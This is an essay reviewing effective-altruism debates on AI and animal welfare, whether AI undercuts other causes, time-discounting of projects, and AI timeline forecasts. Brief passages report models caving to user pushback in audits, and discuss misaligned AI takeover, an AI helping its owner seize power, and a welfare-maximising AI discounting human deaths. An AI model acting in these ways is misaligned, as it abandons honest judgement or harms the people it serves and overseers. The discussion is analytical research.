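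Buhler's argument counts against claims that AI safety is good for every kind of being. It is less useful to a donor, who must still decide what to do with the money even after refusing to guess about wild animals. He mentions some ways to proceed, such as prioritizing humans, ignoring effects whose direction is unknown, or supporting animal-specific work alongside AI safety to compensate for possible harm, but he finds problems with all of them. The last, for example, works only if the donor knows how much compensation is needed.

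**Hannah McKay** of Rethink Priorities challenged the common assumption that AGI would end factory farming by perfecting cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Scientists would have to solve the remaining technical problems, and companies would have to build factories on a huge scale. By one estimate, making just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's present capacity for growing cells. Shoppers would also have to want the products, regulators would have to approve them, and politicians would have to lift their bans. Eight US states had banned cultivated meat by the time of the debate, three of them temporarily.

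She gave these steps chances of 95%, 85%, 50%, 40% and 70%, which multiply to about an 11% chance that everything goes right. She stressed that the numbers were examples and that the steps are not independent. If regulators always moved faster wherever politicians lifted bans, the chance would rise to about 23%. She also set aside futures in which AI transforms governments and markets beyond recognition.

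A fuller report from June 2026, Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat*, assumes that no transformative AI arrives within five years. It predicts that AI will partly ease regulatory delays, tentatively concludes that it won't help with political bans, and finds its effect on consumers unclear. Cultivated meat also may not become enough cheaper than farmed meat to replace it. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* predicts that advanced technology will make both kinds of meat extremely cheap, with their prices depending mostly on the cost of crops such as corn and soy. Cultivated meat saves the feed that an animal uses for bones and thinking, but small animals waste less feed. Shrimp, for example, need under two kilograms of it per kilogram of growth. Farming might therefore last longest for the small species that people farm in the largest numbers.

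### Three ways to help future animals

An advocate who accepts that AI could decide the fate of animals might work on general AI safety, work on how AI systems treat animals, or continue conventional campaigns. Xia (2025), in *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, notes that looking at AI futures from an animal's perspective can change priorities. During the debate week, a participant shared a spreadsheet that compares the first two options by how likely the world is to go badly for people and for animals, how bad each outcome would be, and how much work for one group also helps the other.

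A simple version needs three probabilities. Let *h* be the chance that AI goes well for people, *a* the chance that it goes well for animals if it goes well for people, and *b* the chance that it goes well for animals if it goes badly for people. Counting only animals,

gain from general AI safety = increase in *h* × (*a* − *b*)

gain from animal-specific work = *h* × increase in *a*

Suppose that *h* is 70%, and that some amount of money spent on general safety would raise it by one percentage point. The table shows how much animal-specific work would have to raise *a* with the same money to do equally well.

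| *a* | *b* | Gain for animals from general safety (points) | Increase in *a* needed to match it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.2 | any increase is better |

With Kankyoku's 70% for *a*, general safety is a good way to help animals. He thinks it might be the best way, and suggests that animal advocates share their experience of pressing companies for concessions with AI safety groups, in return for technical help on animals' behalf. With Eckerström Liedholm's 30%, animal-specific work needs only a seventh of a point to match general safety. In the last row, general safety makes things worse for animals. That might happen if a misaligned AI system wiped out farms along with people, and the end of the farms counts as going well for animals. Buhler argues that nobody knows which row is right.

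Conventional campaigns still help animals alive now, and they could also affect *a*. Public concern for animals might shape the values people hold when a lock-in happens, and AI systems learn from what people write about the campaigns. "Whether AI makes other work pointless" covers how the timing of AI affects these campaigns.

### Teaching AI systems about animals

Work on how AI systems treat animals is a young field. Eckerström Liedholm's list of promising projects includes working with AI companies on the documents that govern their systems' behaviour, advising governments, testing how models reason about animals, and bringing together people who do this work. Other projects would generate text for training future systems, or use AI to speed up research on cultivated meat.

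Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, which found only two that mentioned animal welfare. None of about 70 university courses on AI or computer ethics discussed AI's effects on animals. In early 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the many values that Claude should weigh.

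Claude's scores on AnimalHarmBench, a test of how far models' answers take harm to animals into account, rose significantly between the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. Kankyoku first suggested that the new line about animals in the constitution might be the reason, which would have meant a large gain for very little effort. He withdrew the suggestion after further research, and now thinks Claude does better than most rivals because Anthropic tries to give its models values in general, while most other companies focus on making theirs obedient tools. If he is right, the improvement is evidence about that approach to training, and the effect of asking a company to add a sentence about animals is still unknown.

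His team has also run early audits in which another AI system puts pressure on the model being tested. Claude 4.6 maintained its concern for animals when users pushed back, while models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek tended to give in. The team had not yet published full results.

An AI model that gives good answers in a test may not act the same way in real work. A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, which Kankyoku cites, compared the stated preferences of four leading language models with their choices in particular situations. It found that a small change in the prompt often reversed the choice. An AI system that manages a food company's supply chain might determine how millions of hens live, even though nothing in its instructions raises a moral question. Kankyoku therefore wants companies to reward models for identifying such questions unprompted during realistic tasks. Another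 participant in the debate doubted that people could learn much about transformative AI from results on today's language models, because it might work completely differently.

Succeeding in making AI systems value animals could be dangerous too. Eckerström Liedholm warns against giving an AI system a strict duty to maximise the welfare of all animals, because tiny sea creatures are so numerous that the system might treat the death of every human as a minor loss. He prefers open-ended guidance like that in Claude's constitution. He also advises against flooding the internet with text meant to sway future models, since companies would probably resent it. Kankyoku reports that Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worries that if animal advocates lobby companies to train models on particular moral views, other groups will do the same, and the meat industry has far more money.

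According to a summary posted during the debate, Michael Dickens built a cost-effectiveness model in which aligning AI with animals' interests came out only slightly ahead of general alignment work. A modest change in the inputs could erase that lead. The most important input is how far a project shifts the values of a future AI system, and the withdrawn claim about Claude's constitution was the closest anyone in the debate came to measuring it. A company could test this more directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with the sentence about animals and one without, and comparing how they behave when nobody has mentioned ethics.

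## Whether AI makes other work pointless

People who work on malaria or factory farming often hear that AI will soon make their work pointless. Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities heard this at an effective altruism conference, sometimes from people who had begun to doubt their own projects, and published a reply in July 2025. They distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI undercuts a project, meaning that it makes the project's results worth less. The other is that AI work outweighs a project, meaning that it does more good even though the project keeps its value.

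Suppose a donor buys a bednet that will protect a child for three years. If an AI-designed vaccine wipes out malaria after one year, AI has undercut the net, because the last two years of protection are worth nothing. If malaria persists but the same money would have saved more lives through AI safety research, AI work has outweighed the net. Showing that AI undercuts other work takes different evidence from showing that AI work outweighs it, because undercutting depends only on what AI does to the world. It could happen even if every AI safety project were useless.

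### Three ways AI might undercut a project

The optimistic version of the argument is that AI systems aligned with human aims will cure malaria and end factory farming, so nobody needs to work on either now. Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that even if this happens in five years, the results achieved before then are worth having. They add that an AI able to solve everything would solve AI safety too, so the argument is no reason to prefer AI safety. This second answer is weaker because the argument depends on AI being aligned, which safety work is meant to help achieve.

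Their main answer is that solving many problems takes more than intelligence. Excellent treatments for HIV already exist, but political changes in the United States have dismantled programmes that deliver them, leading to an estimated 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. They suggest asking how many separate things have to go right for a project to succeed, whether AI would help with each, and whether opponents would use AI too. No industry profits from drug-resistant malaria, so AI should mostly help against the disease, but meat companies can use AI to make factory farms more efficient and to defend them politically.

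One commenter thought factories for cultivated meat could be built faster than estimated, since rich investors could pay for many plants at once. Clatterbuck agreed that construction was not the main obstacle and thought law and custom were bigger ones. She was unsure how long custom would remain an obstacle if cultivated meat became far cheaper than meat from animals.

The pessimistic version is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else will matter. Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that a nuclear war would also destroy most of what people achieve today, yet few conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. Ord's 10% estimate for existential risk from AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to spend more on AI risk than on nuclear risk. But a 10% chance that everyone dies removes at most 10% of the expected value of other work.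 That work would be pointless only if disaster were both nearly certain and close. Some AI disasters would leave people and animals alive, for example under a permanent dictatorship or with far more factory farms, and work that made such futures less likely or less cruel would become more valuable.

Others expect AI to change the world so unpredictably that today's plans will stop making sense, so they think donors should save their money until things settle down. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* adds a financial reason to save. After AGI arrives, returns on capital might rise and billions of people might lose their jobs, so money saved now could help more people later.

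Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that waiting nearly always brings more information, and that a field which stops work loses the people who would know what to do afterwards. Some knowledge would also survive, since research on what makes chickens suffer will probably still be true whatever happens to the poultry industry. They also suggest that if AI might help or hinder a plan, and nobody knows which, the possibilities can cancel out. But that works only if the possible gains are about as large as the possible losses. A supermarket's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens loses all its value if the supermarket disappears, and it is hard to see what AI could do to double that value.

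All three arguments rest on the assumption that AI will determine nearly everything about the future. Clatterbuck and her co-author compare this with a prediction Bertrand Russell made in 1951. He wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, have fallen back into barbarism, or be living under a single world government. None of these outcomes occurred, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed forecast about a different technology is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to assign some probability to a future in which farms, hospitals and parliaments work much as they do now.

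### The objection about outweighing

Another commenter thought this discussion missed the point. The commenter argued that the main reason to put AI first is that it matters more than anything else, so it makes little difference whether other projects keep their value. Clatterbuck replied that whether AI undercuts other work was a more manageable question than how causes rank overall, and she doubted that AI work always outweighs the rest. She said some projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in areas where AI would help little, and AI might make other projects more valuable. The commenter doubted that this would happen often.

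The commenter is right that a project can keep all its value and still do less good than the alternative. In "Present-day animal welfare against AI risk in one calculation", AI safety did 2,400 times as much good as work for hens if later centuries are very safe, even though the calculation didn't reduce the benefit to hens to account for AI. Halving that benefit would double the ratio but leave AI safety as the better choice. If only beings alive now count, work for hens did ten times as much good as AI safety, and AI would have to eliminate more than 90% of the benefit to hens to reverse the order. Reducing that benefit is most likely to change a donor's choice where the two causes were almost equal, which happened when the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century.

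A third commenter proposed a milder claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90%. Clatterbuck accepted that AI could remove much of the value of many projects, but she rejected any single percentage because AI could also make some problems worse, which would make present work on them more valuable.

### When the benefits arrive

A better way to estimate the loss is to consider when a project's benefits arrive. Suppose AI has a 10% chance each year of making a project worthless from then on. The chance that the project still works in year *t* is 0.9ᵗ, which is 90% in year 1, 59% in year 5 and 12% in year 20. A project with equal benefits in each of years 1 to 5 therefore keeps 74% of its value. One with equal benefits in each of years 11 to 30 keeps 14%, so its total benefits before adjusting for AI would have to be more than five times as large for the two projects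 to be equally valuable.

| Yearly chance that AI voids the plan | Value kept, benefits in years 1–5 | Years 4–18 | Years 11–30 | First column ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 80% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 86% | 58% | 36% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 74% | 35% | 14% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 54% | 13% | 2% | 25 |

The column for years 4 to 18 fits a cage-free campaign that takes three years to get hens out of their cages and then helps them for 15. The table applies to AI safety too. A scheme to train researchers who will do their best work in the 2040s loses as much as a study of wild animals on the same schedule.

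Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, suggest a discount of about 10% a year for work that depends on the world staying roughly normal. They regard their conclusions as tentative because they mostly think about AI rather than animals and wrote the review, which the charity Anima International requested, in two or three days.

Other people's forecasts imply lower rates. Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker for farmed animals at Coefficient Giving, asked in the comments whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in 2050. He thought it would not if there were no physical humans left, people ate completely different food, or they no longer wanted McDonald's. It would still matter if McDonald's survived a radical change, AGI turned out about as important as the internet, or AGI never came. He didn't find the first group of futures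 obviously more likely than the second. If the odds are even, the policy has about a 3% chance of becoming irrelevant each year. Michael Dickens, who expects far more upheaval, gave the policy little more than a 15% chance of mattering in 2050, which implies a yearly chance of becoming irrelevant of about 7%. Someone who agrees with him about 2050 but expects most of the change in the next few years would need a higher rate at first.

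A donor who can't choose between rows should average the share of value a project keeps in each row, not the yearly chances. Suppose the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The slow project would keep 67% of its value in the first case and 2% in the second, an average of 34%. Using the average chance of 11% would instead give only 11%. The quick project keeps 74% on average, only a little more than twice as much as the slow one. Uncertainty about timelines is therefore a reason to keep funding some slow projects.

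According to a guess in a March 2026 EA Forum post, AI makes quick animal welfare projects perhaps three or four times more attractive, relative to slower ones, than they were before. In the table's model, this corresponds to a yearly chance of about 6.5 to 8%. A factor of three or four can decide between projects of similar value, but a slow project that was originally ten times as good would still be better.

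The post also points out that slow plans were fragile before anyone worried about AI. Wild Animal Initiative needs 15 years or more for its work to produce results. During that time it needs steady funding, political stability, democratic institutions, people who still influence nature, and policymakers who consider the environment. If each of these has an independent 2% chance of failing every year, the chance that all five last 15 years is only 22%. Adding a 10% yearly chance that AI voids the plan reduces this to about 4.5%. The post still makes a case for a small amount of funding, because if the field closed, the chance that its methods turn out to work would be lost.

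### Bednets, deworming and schools

A bednet lasts about three years, so AI would make little difference to the value of donating one unless it transformed malaria control within about four years of the donation. GiveWell was still funding nets in 2026. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* describes a grant for 92 million of them, half of which GiveWell believed nobody else would have funded. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, says that AGI timelines don't affect their daily work, though the charity closely follows progress on vaccines, gene drives and insecticides.

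The later years of a child saved by a bed net don't need the discount in the table. Even if AI cures malaria ten years from now, she needs the net to survive until then, and only a catastrophe would take away the years after that. If she would otherwise live another 60 years, and there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years, her expected remaining life falls from 60 years to 55. Commenters on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* pointed out that AI might also lengthen or improve her life, which would make saving her more valuable.

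Deworming loses much more, because charities treat children for parasitic worms partly in the hope that they will earn more as adults, decades later. GiveWell reduces expected future earnings by 4% for each year of delay. In 2022, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* noted that only 1.4 percentage points of this rate covered the chance of major changes to the world. Using a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, the post suggested an overall rate of 7%, which would cut the estimated value of deworming by about 45%. Sanjay Joshi of the charity analysts SoGive recommended a smaller increase, to 4.8%, which would cut it by about 15%. He found that changing the rate had much less effect on the estimated value of GiveWell's other charities.

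*Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* makes the same point about other programmes that raise incomes slowly. If AI makes everyone richer, a few extra dollars a day will mean less to the people who receive them. But that wealth might take years to reach the poorest countries, and until then the money would matter as much as ever. So even within global health, AI may barely change the value of one programme and cut another's by nearly half.

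AI can also make global health and education work more valuable. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* cited at least two studies of AI tutoring in African countries that found extraordinarily large effects. *AI for Health*, by Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues, reviewed 258 organisations that use AI in health and identified six ways AI could improve people's health. This evidence concerns existing software, which another commenter warned against confusing with AGI. The commenter compared this to treating spacecraft and fuel-efficient cars as the same topic because both are "vehicles".

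### Nuclear war and pandemics

AI may increase the danger of both nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so work to prevent them could become more valuable. Clatterbuck gives the example of making the ingredients for biological weapons harder to buy. At present, lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers. Suppose that only two out of 100 would-be attackers know how to make a weapon, and that controls on ingredients stop half of those who do. The controls then prevent one attack. If AI raises the number who know how from two to 40, the same controls prevent 20 attacks.

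How long a project takes still matters within these causes. In the discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, one commenter suggested moving away from large cuts in nuclear arsenals and widespread germ-killing ultraviolet light, because both would probably take too long. The commenter preferred reducing the chance that AI causes a nuclear war, setting up early warning of pandemics, and preparing to expand the response quickly once an outbreak starts. Similar reasoning on climate change would favour adapting to disasters in the next couple of decades over reducing emissions.

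Clatterbuck and her co-author argue that some of this work, such as systems for tracking pathogens and coordinating governments, could also be useful in an AI crisis. This is plausible, but whether to fund pandemic work for that reason depends on what the same money could achieve if donors spent it directly on governing AI.

### What animal advocates could do

Vaintrob and West advise advocates to judge a campaign by what it achieves before AI transforms the world, unless they have a specific reason to expect its effects to last longer. An analysis of Anima International's work in Poland had assumed a median of 37 years before companies' cage-free promises became irrelevant. Under an alternative schedule that allows for AI, which Vaintrob and West call oversimplified, the median falls to nine years. West pointed out that companies have already felt justified in abandoning promises when egg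 prices rose by about 40%, and that managers in a world run by robots would find it even easier to justify doing so.

At 10% a year, a campaign that helps hens in years 4 to 18 keeps 35% of its value, so the cautious estimate falls from 0.33 to about 0.12 healthy human years per dollar. If the AI figures stay the same and only living beings count, the hen campaign would still do nearly four times as much good per dollar as AI safety. But if future people count and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, AI safety goes from nearly tied with the hen campaign to doing about three and a half times as much good per dollar.

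The natural response is to look for faster projects. Harris (2025) warns in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, so advocates can't just relabel their current work as a short-term strategy. He gives the example of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with farmers to introduce more humane slaughter. Grilo, commenting on Vaintrob and West's review, estimated that a donation to that charity starts to help shrimp after about 19 months and continues to do so for ten years. The donation would keep 84% of its value if only the first ten years after it was made counted, and 34% if only the first five did.

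Harris is doubtful about going all the way in this direction, because he thinks ending factory farming before transformative AI arrives would matter far more for the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years. He describes five other options:

- predicting what AI will change and preparing for it, for example by opposing bans on cultivated meat
- making AI systems, or the people who control them, care more about animals
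- building skills and financial reserves
- working on the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer
- moving into AI safety for the sake of all sentient beings

He leaves open which is best, but begs advocates who expect transformative AI soon not to continue as if nothing had changed. Vaintrob and West are more cautious, and conclude that the movement doesn't yet need radical changes. They think many of the new projects that combine AI and animals have no reliable way to affect a transformed world. They would most like someone to find ways to prevent bad lock-ins. For example, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, and if such a rule became permanent, it might keep farms running after people stopped wanting meat. They also expect farmed animals to be replaced, as oxen and messenger pigeons were, which would leave wild animals as the most likely victims in the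 long run. Research on wild animals should therefore be discounted most heavily for delay, but it concerns the animals most likely to be around after AI transforms the world. That justifies funding it only if there is some reason to think its results will still be used.

Taylor (2025) had worked towards ending factory farming and building a community of wild animal advocates by 2100. In *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?*, he writes that if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, he would have the movement aim instead to align advanced AI and those who control it with animals' interests by 2030. A commenter on his post argued instead that if today's methods will soon stop working, advocates should use the proven ones as fast as they can.

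Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, sorts the options by the future in which each would be useful. If superintelligence is a long way off, there is time for moral philosophy, traditional advocacy and efforts to widen the moral circle. If it is close and researchers are on track to align it, advocates should try to make sure it cares about all sentient beings. If it is close and they are not on track, he thinks none of this work will help, and the priority is to prevent disaster, for instance by campaigning for a pause in AI development. He wants the community to cover all three futures while individuals specialise. One commenter objected that the categories overlap, because AI researchers might complete decades of theoretical work in a short time, and because an AI that obeys its owner could help that owner seize power.

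In *The future will be weirder than that*, Dickens rejects one of Harris's examples. He thinks it makes no sense to expect AI to perfect cultivated meat while today's lobbyists and regulators remain in charge. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence changes politics as thoroughly as it changes food. But if cheap cultivated meat arrives even a few years before ordinary politics ends, a ban could affect enormous numbers of animals in that time. Advocates who want to fight bans should therefore say how long they expect that period to last. Dickens still sees some merit in traditional advocacy, both because AI may be slow to arrive and because its effects may be too hard to predict.

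*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* defends traditional advocacy more firmly. Its author expects regulation to hold back AI as it did nuclear power, which was strictly regulated after a few accidents and supplies about 9% of the world's electricity after some 70 years. In the essay's scenario, governments restrict AI after accidents or terrorism involving it kill dozens or hundreds of people. Even if AI made cultivated meat cheap, advocates would still have to overcome the political and consumer resistance described in "Animals in the long-run future". And if factory farming were certain to end by 2035, ending it a day sooner would still be good.

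That last argument doesn't depend on the comparison with nuclear power. It is a good answer to the claim that helping animals now is pointless, but not to the claim that AI safety would do more good. The author very much doubts that readers have anything more important to work on, but doesn't compare animal welfare with AI safety. West replied that the essay underestimates how far AI could change the world, though he thinks it can be reasonable to choose work that does good only if AI develops slowly, since the alternatives are often more speculative. He encouraged people who make that choice to estimate the odds and to check whether their work could produce results sooner.

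## How confident one can be about AI timelines and AI risk

The value of AI safety work depends on when transformative AI arrives, and so does how much AI might reduce the value of slower projects. Informed people still disagree about the date by a decade or more. Some of the best-known forecasters revised their estimates several times between late 2025 and November 2026, first to later dates and then to earlier ones.

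### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of AI timelines. The group is known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Its main milestone is the automated coder, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030.

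In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reports how much they disagree in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The table also includes an estimate that Toby Ord published in 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
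| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |

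The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. AI might replace programmers years before it can do every other job, so Halstead and Erdil probably disagree less than their dates suggest. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made clear that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slowed AI down, the dates would move back, and the group has published proposals for doing so.

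One of the group's methods extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder around May 2028.

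The date is sensitive to the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, and starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027.

The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the programming tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Halstead thought the model's estimates of 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035 were overconfident, and lowered them to the ones in the table.

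### Errors in both directions

Events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. The group that wrote it estimated in April that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%. These figures are averages, and some predictions were much further off. By the group's own estimate, mentioned in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue at the leading AI companies was at 80% of its predicted level and has since passed it. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

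Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the company's prediction precise enough to test, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true.

Other forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five over five years. A survey of AI researchers found that their expected dates came about 30% closer between 2022 and 2023. The AI Futures Project wrote in April that AI had improved at programming faster than the project had expected over the previous few months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar correction. It predicts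 that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to check. For 90% reliability, it predicts a limit more like hours or days.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median was 2027 when he started writing *AI 2027*, and late 2029 by the end of 2025. In January 2026, the Croatian news site tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse postponed?") reported that his team expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. By April, his median had moved earlier, to mid-2028. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

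The November changes followed a report by METR, whose staff had examined the pace of work inside Anthropic. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post reviewing the reactions, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants to pause development. The post's author thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and worries that some people are overreacting. The author also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because the AI companies had already described how fast they were moving.

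Despite this record, the forecasts may still be useful, since the forecasters revised them in response to evidence. But a leading forecaster's median moved by more than a year in a few months, so it is unwise to rely on a plan that only works if the current median is right.

### Planning for many dates

Ord similarly thinks the usual argument between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, and that most people should have "broad" ones, which spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Most of those people have wide ranges themselves, which is easy to miss when they state only one year.

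Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, whom people usually associate with short timelines. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Acting as if the most likely term were certain would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

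He warns governments not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to pick the date they like. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, and by then only the crudest responses will be left.

A wide range of possible dates also matters because the world will change before the later ones. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, today's leading companies and governments will probably still be in charge. By 2035, different companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have transformed the politics of AI. People who take later dates seriously have less reason to tailor their plans to today's politicians, or to make claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by 2030.

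They also have more reason to found organisations, train students or write books. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He had once thought it was too late for him to write another one. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. "Whether AI makes other work pointless" applies this kind of discount to other causes.

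Some of the forecasts Ord cites have since moved earlier. Kokotajlo's probability for roughly the same milestone before 2029 has risen from 28% to over 50%, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, now gives 2040 for full automation. These changes make early dates more important, but they don't justify ignoring later ones. Erdil still gives an 80% chance that AI will not surpass every human expert before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* takes a more alarmed view but gives much the same advice. It rejects plans that assume AI won't transform the world in 2027, and also plans with no fallback if it doesn't.

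### Whether early dates deserve most of the effort

A commenter agreed with much of Ord's argument but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. They gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that early arrival is more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. They added that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI comes soon.

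A post on the blog Multiplier shows how much this can matter. It divides the important decisions about AI by period, using rough estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Someone could start a policy job in 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes each later year 40% more productive, though this advantage fades after 2036. Up to 2036, the job gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 units of impact, and the degree gives 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

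The author then supposes that work does three times as much good if the key decisions come before 2029. Under that assumption, the job gives 90 units and the degree still gives 63. The factor of three comes from a loosely related question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff, and the author says it could be totally wrong. But any multiplier above 1.2 favours the job, so even someone who thinks early work has only a modest advantage should probably start now.

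Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question that advantage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if a particular timeline is correct. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, a current American company is probably the first to reach automation, improvements in software drive very rapid progress, and institutions have little time to respond. By 2035, governments and companies have had years to get used to AI, but China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

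Taylor and MacAskill accept that people may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover more if AI arrives early. But the benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would then be. They estimate how good it would be by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation.

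Taylor estimates a 24% chance of extreme concentration of power in the 2027 scenario. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries and, if it does, a 22% chance that a tiny group then takes control. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining the advantage and, if it does, about a 50% chance that a tiny group takes control. In the 2035 scenario, American dominance is less likely, and less likely to lead to a coup, but the risk from Chinese dominance is three times as high, and the total is about 20%. By 2045 it is about 25%.

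Multiplying all four probabilities gives the value of a future without an AI takeover as a fraction of the value of a near-best one. Taylor's figures are 0.21 for the 2027 scenario, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but this leaves the order unchanged.) They disagree about how good the future is likely to be, but both estimate that it is about 30 to 50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one.

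The table combines averages of their ratios with invented figures for the probability of each scenario and for how much the same effort could reduce takeover risk if it were designed for that scenario.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Cut in takeover risk (points) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the future without takeover | 1 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

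Work aimed at 2035 comes out ahead, even though the same work can cut the risk 1.5 times as much in 2027. But this ranking is sensitive to the probabilities. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which are closer to Kokotajlo's latest view, the products become 0.75, 0.42 and 0.08, and work aimed at 2027 comes out well ahead.

The commenter's point about transfer matters just as much. If AI arrived in 2035 and work designed for 2027 still had a fifth of the effect of work designed for 2035, the 2027 work would gain another 0.11. The two would then be equal, unless work designed for 2035 also had some effect if AI arrived in 2027. Transfer from 2027 to 2035 seems plausible for technical safety research, since a method that works in 2027 may still be useful in 2035, but less plausible for efforts to influence a particular White House official.

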